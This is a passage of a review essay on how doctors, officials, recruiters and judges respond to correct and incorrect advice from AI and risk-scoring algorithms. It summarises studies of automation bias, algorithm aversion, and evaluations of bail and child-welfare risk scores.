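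Overall, the assistant improved the doctors' work. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which at least one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The first diagnosis was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. Doctors in both conditions worked without their usual reference sources, so the assistant might help less in a real clinic. One of the study's authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

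Good advice can help doctors only if they are willing to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors in the United States a video of an actor describing chest pain. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

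Much of the gain came from one question. Only 12% of the doctors initially gave the correct answer, to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many doctors switched. But when the researchers repeated the question with ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If the doctors had received that advice and been just as open to it, most of them could have stayed with their mistake.

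This trial had no planted errors and only one patient's story, so it provides little evidence about whether the doctors would have rejected bad advice. It randomised the patient's race and sex but gave every doctor AI advice, so some of the improvement might have come from the chance to reconsider. GPT-4 received a written description of the patient's heart trace that named the abnormality, whereas the doctors had to spot it themselves. The researchers think this made little difference, because the patient would have been at moderate risk either way.

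In an earlier trial, doctors gained little from a model that outperformed them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave doctors complex written cases and randomly chose half the doctors to have access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be under-reliance, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

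### Estimates, drug doses and X-rays

When a decision is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the AI's suggestion. Researchers often measure this movement as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors judging cancer risk with AI moved 54%.

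*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts judged 20 images alone and then again with AI two weeks later, with a time limit on half the images each time. The experts changed a correct assessment to a wrong one in about 7% of their estimates with AI. In a statistical model, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The researchers interpret this as anchoring.

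That interpretation is debatable. If an expert and an AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, giving them equal weight is sensible, and the experts' estimates did improve overall with AI. Moving towards advice is harmful only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgment. Some of the 7% may also reflect inconsistency, because people rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of it did.

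Doctors caught most errors in an experiment where the wrong advice was dangerous. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues built a mock intensive care room with a mannequin as the patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw recommended doses that they believed came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

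The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to administer them automatically. Including cases in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion instead raises the figure to 92%, assuming the senior doctor would have caught the error. The nurse's scripted attempts to change a doctor's mind succeeded 5% of the time.

These doctors worked in conditions that favoured catching unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was under time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the system had never been tested on current patients. The researchers acknowledge that their strict definition of an unsafe dose may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. It is hard to say how many of those decisions were mistakes, because the best doses for patients with sepsis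 are unknown.

Eye-tracking recordings from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But they did not return to the chart or monitor more often, which suggests that they recognised the doses as wrong from what they already knew. Recognising a dangerous dose did not necessarily stop it from influencing them, since the weight of advice (how far they moved their own prescriptions towards the recommendation) did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

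Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a model that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on X-rays from a hospital. The participants were 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students. They first decided whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence. They could change their minds at each stage.

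The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Nine of the 21 showed an abnormality, so a person who always answered "no abnormality" would also have been right on 12. The AI's feedback still generally improved participants' accuracy, except on examinations where the AI was wrong and, among students, on those with an abnormality. All groups trusted the AI less by the end. Each participant saw only three examinations, so the study is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

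### Agreement without influence

In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four medical studies in which 330 clinicians made about 15,000 decisions on material such as MRI scans, heart traces and X-rays. They measured agreement with AI separately from the AI's influence, which they define as its capacity to change a person's mind or their confidence in a decision.

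Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on the quality of those decisions varied widely. The AI influenced clinicians most on X-rays, where the researchers' index of influence reached 0.27. With MRI scans, clinicians tended to keep their first answer even when the AI could have corrected it. The researchers call this self-anchoring, and it limited the benefit of good advice. A hospital could see high agreement both when clinicians self-anchor and when they over-rely on the AI, which spreads the harm of bad advice, yet need opposite remedies for the two problems.

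### Experience, time pressure and difficulty

Wrong suggestions generally influence experienced clinicians less, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and among the pathology experts. In Pesapane's study, when radiologists saw the AI first, the least experienced followed altered recommendations in 41.7% of readings, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. But the study had only six radiologists, two in each group, so the difference could reflect individual habits.

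A larger study of skin conditions found a sharper difference. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, with an AI that explained its diagnoses in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, but the doctors' accuracy held steady, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, though the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

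The intensive care study suggests that less experienced doctors can make up for their inexperience by asking for help. Doctors with under five years in intensive care requested a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. They stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, while their seniors did so for 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. This protection can't show up in an experiment where everyone works alone, and a doctor on a night shift may have no one to ask.

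Experience may protect less well against omission errors. The screening readers tested by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience, yet they missed many more cancers when the tool left them unmarked. An unmarked image gives an expert no wrong diagnosis to disagree with. The study included no beginners, so it does not show whether they would have done even worse.

Doctors may not learn from a system's mistakes even with experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to decide whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into more and less sensitive groups. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for neither in a second. The doctors had enough information to notice that the classification was wrong, but they kept trusting it. In the second experiment, they did not even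 realise that the treatment was ineffective.

Only the pathology experiment varied time pressure directly. With less time, the experts relied on the AI more. They did not change correct assessments to wrong ones more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites some earlier studies that found less reliance on automation when time was short. The effect may depend on whether using the advice saves time or takes extra time.

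The results fit the idea that clinicians catch wrong advice more often when it is easier to check, although no experiment has varied the difficulty of checking while holding everything else constant. Intensive care doctors could see at once that an extreme dose was dangerous, and most would have stopped it. Pesapane's radiologists had to notice a shift of one category, and missed it about a third of the time. Sánchez hypothesizes that the benefits of AI have a similar explanation, since a radiologist can check a marked region by looking at it, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of an error.

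Explanations did not reliably help doctors reject wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that explained its output lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. But the radiologists in Pesapane's study followed altered recommendations about half as often when the recommendations came with heatmaps.

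It is also unclear whether wrong advice is more persuasive because it comes from a machine. In the cooperation game, advice changed people's choices when it came from an AI but not when it came from an expert. But in an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. For medical decisions, at least, some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice when uncertain.

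### From the experiments to patients

The randomised trial with planted errors gives the clearest evidence that wrong advice can cause doctors to make mistakes, because the doctors who received it were chosen at random. The screening study supports the same conclusion for missed cancers. These experiments don't show how often such mistakes occur in practice, because the advice in them was wrong much more often than a hospital would accept.

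| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, last 40 mammograms | 30% | Researchers prepared the suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | A commercial tool made them, and researchers selected the cases |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, group with flawed advice | 50% | Researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations |
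| Festor and colleagues | 33% | Researchers prepared the doses |
| Rainey and colleagues | 43% | A model made them on hospital X-rays |

Researchers have a practical reason to use high error rates, because if an AI were wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor would have to judge 600 cases to see 12 errors. But the error rate can determine whether AI appears to help or harm. Suppose that, whatever the error rate, right advice raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 32, the size of the fall on missed cancers in the screening study. If 30% of the advice is wrong, accuracy changes by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 32 = −6.1 points. If 5% is wrong, it changes by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 32 = +3.15 points.

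Clinicians would probably also respond differently in practice. Frequent errors in an experiment may make doctors suspicious, as the radiographers' falling trust suggests, and people who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Both effects would make the experiment understate the harm from each wrong suggestion. But participants have no patient to protect and may try less hard than they would at work, which would make it overstate the harm. An organisation therefore cannot simply multiply a figure such as 32 points by its own system's error rate to estimate the harm.

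Measuring the net effect on patients requires a different kind of trial, one that randomises patients and tracks their outcomes. In Sweden, the MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Radiologists may still have missed some tumours because the AI did not mark them, but in that programme the additional cancers they found outnumbered any they missed.

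## Experiments with officials, recruiters and security decisions

The clinicians who received wrong advice were mostly judging existing facts, such as whether a mammogram showed cancer. Caseworkers and recruiters more often predict how a person will behave, and they may already have opinions about that person's sex, nationality or ethnic group. This can lead to another error, which researchers call selective adherence, where people follow advice that fits a stereotype and disregard advice that does not.

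In experiments outside medicine, professionals deferred to AI less automatically than many of the clinicians did, but they were not good at spotting bad advice. In hiring and lending, AI advice changed whom they chose even when they followed it only loosely.

### Public officials

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted the prediction. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In an experiment with 605 participants, those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than the others, which counts against the idea that people defer to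 machines as such.

An experiment with 904 participants gave the same result. This time the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so people may use any advice selectively, not only advice from AI.

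When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal for comparison.

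Their test for automation bias is also narrow. It measures whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, so someone who accepted wrong advice from both would not count as biased. And participants had the contrary evidence in front of them, as the students did in Skitka's written scenarios, whereas a caseworker who has to search a long file for it might never find it.

In another Dutch experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which uses data to forecast crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust.

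Selten and colleagues conclude that officers may be able to correct a faulty system, because they do not follow it blindly, but that a fair system may not correct an officer's bias. Officers who followed only the recommendations that matched their first impression would make the same decisions without the system, although the records would show a high rate of agreement.

### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a sum of money, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much to give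 back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. A "generic" model took applicants' gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left both out. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had help from the generic AI, a third from the fair AI and a third from neither. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

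Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the advice changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men, and their choices shifted further against Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one.

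The Commission's EU Policy Lab reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024) and that they followed unfair AI as readily as fair AI (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both descriptions fit the data, because the overseers rejected a lot of advice but did not single out the discriminatory advice. An employer who saw only how often they rejected the AI's advice might have thought they were reviewing it independently.

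The experiment provides less support for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that prejudiced professionals might use accurate ratings as a baseline and adjust them to suit their own preferences. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one, although the AI's own bias also affected those choices.

The payments rewarded performance and not fairness, which may have discouraged the professionals from correcting discrimination. Employers can create a similar conflict. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI. Their views may not be typical, since they had volunteered for the interviews.

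The professionals saw every characteristic of both applicants next to the AI's grades, whereas a recruiter using ordinary software may have to open each application to find that information. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues warn that AI recommendations on a dashboard might lead recruiters to accept them without thinking. In their experiment, participants who checked the recommendations more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants.

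Malin, Fleiß and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, where participants could search for information on applicants whom an AI had ranked. Those who did not search chose worse applicants. Participants also tended to leave the AI's ranking as it was, which is a form of status quo bias. In both experiments, however, participants decided how much to check, and careful people may also be better at choosing applicants.

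### Identifying aircraft

The best-known experiments on security decisions used members of the public and students, not serving officers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most trials, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

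Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. Such people might know enough to feel that they understood it, but not enough to recognise its limits. The researchers measured how much participants had heard about AI (familiarity), how they did on a short quiz (knowledge) and whether they had used AI or written computer code (experience). They then estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after advice from the AI:

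| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

As Horowitz and Kahn had predicted, reliance rose and then fell as participants' background in AI increased. But the percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong, so the fall among people with the most background could mean less over-reliance, more under-reliance or both. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that background in AI helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice rounds, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background increased. The results are least certain for the most knowledgeable people, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants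 got full marks on the quiz.

The task also makes it hard to tell when relying on the AI was a mistake, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. In practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, little better than guessing. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

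In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In a statistical model of the easier trials, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

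Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusts for these scores and for background in AI, but not for nationality or for the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues classed about 45% of the trials as algorithm aversion, meaning that the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. However, the analysis seems to include all the trials with AI advice, although they describe it as covering only those in which the AI contradicted the participant. The 702 members of the public each had five easier trials and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly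 1,580 trials, and the analysis includes 1,592. The AI should have contradicted participants in only some of these, so many of the people classed as averse may already have been right. If so, the figures for accepting wrong advice are probably too low, because they include people who were already wrong and had no correct answer to give up.

Participants could change their answer only after receiving a recommendation, so neither experiment tested for omission errors. No study in this section is equivalent to the screening experiment in which radiologists missed cancers that the AI had not marked. A fraud investigator who looks only at the claims a system flags could make the same kind of error.

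### Why people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion often arises after people see an algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had volunteers bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Volunteers who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them inaccurate, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

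Losing some trust after a mistake is reasonable, since the mistake is evidence about the system's accuracy. But a system that makes mistakes may still be more accurate than a person working alone. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a caseworker working alone is right 80% of the time. The system has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in the first ten cases. A caseworker who stops using it after seeing that mistake can expect to make 20 mistakes in the next 100 cases instead of 10.

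However, people sometimes keep relying on a bad system. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The doctors Vinas and colleagues tested also kept trusting an AI that had misclassified patients.

One possible reason for the difference is that a mistake can put people off only if they recognise it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed volunteers how each forecast had turned out. Professionals often don't get this feedback. A recruiter, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they could not judge their own performance or the AI's without it.

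Those professionals had not seen the AI fail, so feedback cannot explain why they followed it so little. They may have trusted their own judgment more, or preferred other applicants. Kahn and colleagues note that their own measure likewise cannot distinguish people who distrust an AI from people who are confident in their first answer. Some of what researchers call algorithm aversion may therefore have little to do with distrust of algorithms.

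Automation bias seems more likely when finding contrary evidence takes effort. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants and the Joint Research Centre's professionals could see all the evidence alongside the advice, and neither group deferred automatically. Participants in the recruitment experiments had to look for the contrary evidence, and some did not. This fits the mental shortcut explanation, although the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

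According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on how people respond to erroneous algorithmic scores, the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether automation bias or algorithm aversion will dominate. It cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. When a system rarely fails, people have less reason to check it and see fewer mistakes that would make them distrust it.

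Military accidents have involved both overreliance on automated systems and mistaken rejection of their output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which identification errors by the automated Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths. Standard practice had been to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

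Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names. An organisation that responded to the Act by teaching its staff only to doubt the AI could make them reject more of its correct suggestions.

### People and AI together

Over-reliance and under-reliance both reduce what people gain from working with AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) estimated the net effect of working with AI from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These experiments provided 370 measurements comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

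On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23. The first result is encouraging for an organisation that wants to improve its staff's decisions, but in many of these experiments either the person or the AI would probably have done better without the other.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and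 colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There is also an arithmetical reason, since the same reviewer can improve a weaker AI's results but worsen a stronger one's.

Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when people had to make a decision, as professionals do when they review a suggestion. They did better at creating content, such as text or images, with an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But only about a tenth of the measurements involved creating content, and the gain could be due to chance.

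These averages describe older AI systems, and many of the experiments used online volunteers. They also set a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better, and may not be legally allowed to let the AI decide alone. Still, the EDPS reached a similar conclusion in 2025, calling it misleading to assume that combining people and machines produces better results. It cites a warning that a combination can have "the worst of both worlds", for example when human bias undermines an algorithm's consistency.

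## What records of AI-assisted decisions show

In most of the experiments, the researchers knew the right answer to each case and could count how often people missed it. Records of real decisions cover professionals whose choices affect patients, defendants and families, but the records often don't include the right answer. A bail judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

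### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome of a case, and the professional's decision determines which labels anyone can see. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants learns only how people behave when a judge has considered them safe enough to release, so it may be wrong about everyone else.

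The same gap makes it hard to compare a judge with an algorithm. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 8 of those 80 commit a new offence or miss a court date, a failure rate of 10%. An algorithm would have released all 100. Its failure rate would have been 8% if none of the 20 detained defendants would have failed, and 28% if all of them would have. Both figures are consistent with the records, so the records cannot show whether the judge or the algorithm did better.

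Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the decision system that the evaluation is meant to improve. Researchers need some element of chance, such as a rota that sends similar defendants to different judges, or a trial that shows the algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases.

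### Judges who override bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used the judges' rota to study 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness.

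The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so the recommendations still influenced the judges.

A judge may override a recommendation because they prefer to release more people, without thinking that the algorithm misjudged anyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have failed if the 83% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

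This comparison requires estimating outcomes for people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. The researchers could do this because the rota gave judges similar defendants, and the judges released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, 12% fail under judges who release 80% of them and 14% fail under judges who release 90%. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate that 16% would fail if the court released them all. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores. Without the rota, the same records would have been consistent with any share of the judges from 0% to 98% doing worse than the algorithm.

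With it, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. At the court's overall release rate of 83%, that is about two additional failures for every 100 defendants.

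These better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores and records, so a court administrator could not have identified them by override rate. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial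 resources.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the findings about the better judges as suggestive because there were only 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates are too imprecise to identify reliably which individual judges beat the algorithm. The city's rules also favoured the algorithm, because its bail judges may by law consider only the risk of failure, which is what the algorithm predicts. A sentencing judge, who has several aims, may have good reasons to depart from a risk score. The bail judges also usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so professionals who spend time with the person they are assessing may have more to add.

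Overrides can also be unfair, even when each one looks defensible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low-risk and moderate-risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Researchers looked for similar selective adherence among Dutch civil servants and did not find it. The paper also cites a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations, some of which were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

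A recommendation may influence judges for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky bail cases with and without explicit recommendations to the judge. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. That fits the survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers valued such tools for reducing their professional risks.

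### A randomised trial of risk scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score in its court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The judge can then release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return, or demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

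*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the PSA had little overall effect. The judge gave a signature bond to 74.4% of people when he or she had the PSA, and to 74.8% without it. There were hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

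In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge went against its recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them by 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce the judge's error rate.

They could measure this without knowing how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Let *q* be the share of people who would commit a new crime on a signature bond. In each group, the records show *a*, the share of people who received a signature bond and committed a crime, and *b*, the share who received one and did not. The judge makes an error with everyone in *a*, and also by demanding cash from people who would not have offended, whose share is 1 − *q* − *b*. The error rate is therefore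 *a* + 1 − *q* − *b*. Nobody knows *q*, but chance decided who went into which group, so it should be about the same in both. Subtracting one error rate from the other removes it:

change in error rate = (*a* − *b*) with the PSA − (*a* − *b*) without it.

In the first year's data, *a* was 21.3% and *b* was 53.1% with the PSA, compared with 22.4% and 52.4% without it. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method assumes that the PSA affects people only through the judge's decision.

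*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which covers the whole period. The PSA moved decisions in the direction it recommended. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all cases with the PSA led to a new crime, compared with 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

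Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County. The second is that cash bail seemed to have little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a reviewer who made perfect use of perfectly accurate scores could hardly have reduced crime, although making fewer needless demands for cash would still have been worthwhile.

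Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that using the PSA without a judge would have led to worse decisions, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have faced cash bail. A large language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse.

This result appears to contradict what Angelova and colleagues found, but the two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the judge, which worsened its measured performance. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so harshness could not affect their result. Their algorithm had also been developed and tested on the city's own defendants. Whether a judge should defer to a risk score depends on how well the score works locally, and results from elsewhere cannot establish that.

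### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In the bail studies, nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers real cases that came closer to an experiment with planted errors. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

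The county later discovered that the tool had displayed wrong scores because some database queries had returned zeros in error. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

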